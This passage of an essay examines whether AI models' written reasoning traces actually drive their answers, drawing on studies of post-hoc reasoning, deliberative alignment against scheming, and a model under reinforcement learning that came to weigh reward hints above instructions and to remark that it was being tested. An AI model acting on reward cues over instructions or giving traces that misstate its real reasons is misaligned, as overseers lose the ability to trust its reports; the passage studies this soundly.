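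The experiment is useful because the two copies learned from the same reasoning. A reader could find identical steps in both that are necessary for the answer in only one. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces post-hoc reasoning, because the answer was in the prompt both in training and when the researchers measured necessity, so the model could copy it.

Liu and colleagues trained a third copy to write reasoning about an unrelated task before giving the right answer. For example, it might write a calculation about dates when asked about a string of digits. They hoped the model would learn to solve the problem internally while it wrote irrelevant text, but training it to do this without losing accuracy proved hard. On tasks like these, it seems hard to train a model not to depend on what it writes, which fits the theorems about work that a model cannot do in one pass.

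Liu and colleagues cite two warnings that traces may be reliable guides to a model's computations only on tasks it can't do without them. One is from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other is from Schoen and colleagues, who tested deliberative alignment as a way to stop models from scheming. Models seldom need a trace to refuse a request, so a model trained to cite a safety rule may give a less trustworthy account of its decision than one trained to count swaps, even if the rule is the one its developers wanted it to follow.

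### When a trained practice governs action

All of these traces come from training, but they differ in how much they affect what the model does. Liu and colleagues observe that developers usually reward correct answers but not reliance on the trace, which explains part of the difference. This matters little on a hard calculation, because the model needs the working to get the answer, so rewarding the answer also rewards working that leads to it. On an easy question, or one whose answer is in the prompt, the model can get the same reward whatever the trace contains.

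A hospital might face a similar problem with the doctor who learned to ask what else could explain a fever. If it checks only whether her notes list other possible illnesses, she may learn to fill in the list after deciding on flu. She has more reason to use the list if the hospital checks whether her patients recover, at least for cases she would otherwise get wrong. Her training explains why she writes the list in both cases, but the list is more likely to affect what she prescribes in the second.

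Even a reward for correct answers doesn't guarantee that a practice will work elsewhere, so a trace can govern a model's action and make it worse. R1-Zero's training favoured whatever led to right answers on the problems DeepSeek chose. Persistence helps on those problems, but similar persistence may have led the reasoning models in Jang and colleagues' study back to the usual Fibonacci puzzle when the rabbits in the version they were given were infertile.

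Training can also introduce considerations that its designers never intended. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model undergoing reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. As training continued, hints about what would earn a reward influenced the model more than direct instructions did. Its developers had also noticed the model writing more often that it was being tested for alignment. Whether the scenario was real was not an especially prominent concern in its reasoning, although the developers had at first supposed that the model was trying to work this out.

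The origin test requires this kind of evidence, which follows one model's considerations as its training changes. The evidence favours Bourdieu's followers on where the considerations come from. They could say that the model had acquired a feel for the game of being graded without being taught the rules. Archer's followers could answer that a model which weighs a hint against an instruction may act differently because of the weighing. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with both claims, since training on better reasons changed the models' arguments and conduct together. Nobody has yet exchanged those models' arguments to test whether their conduct changes to match.
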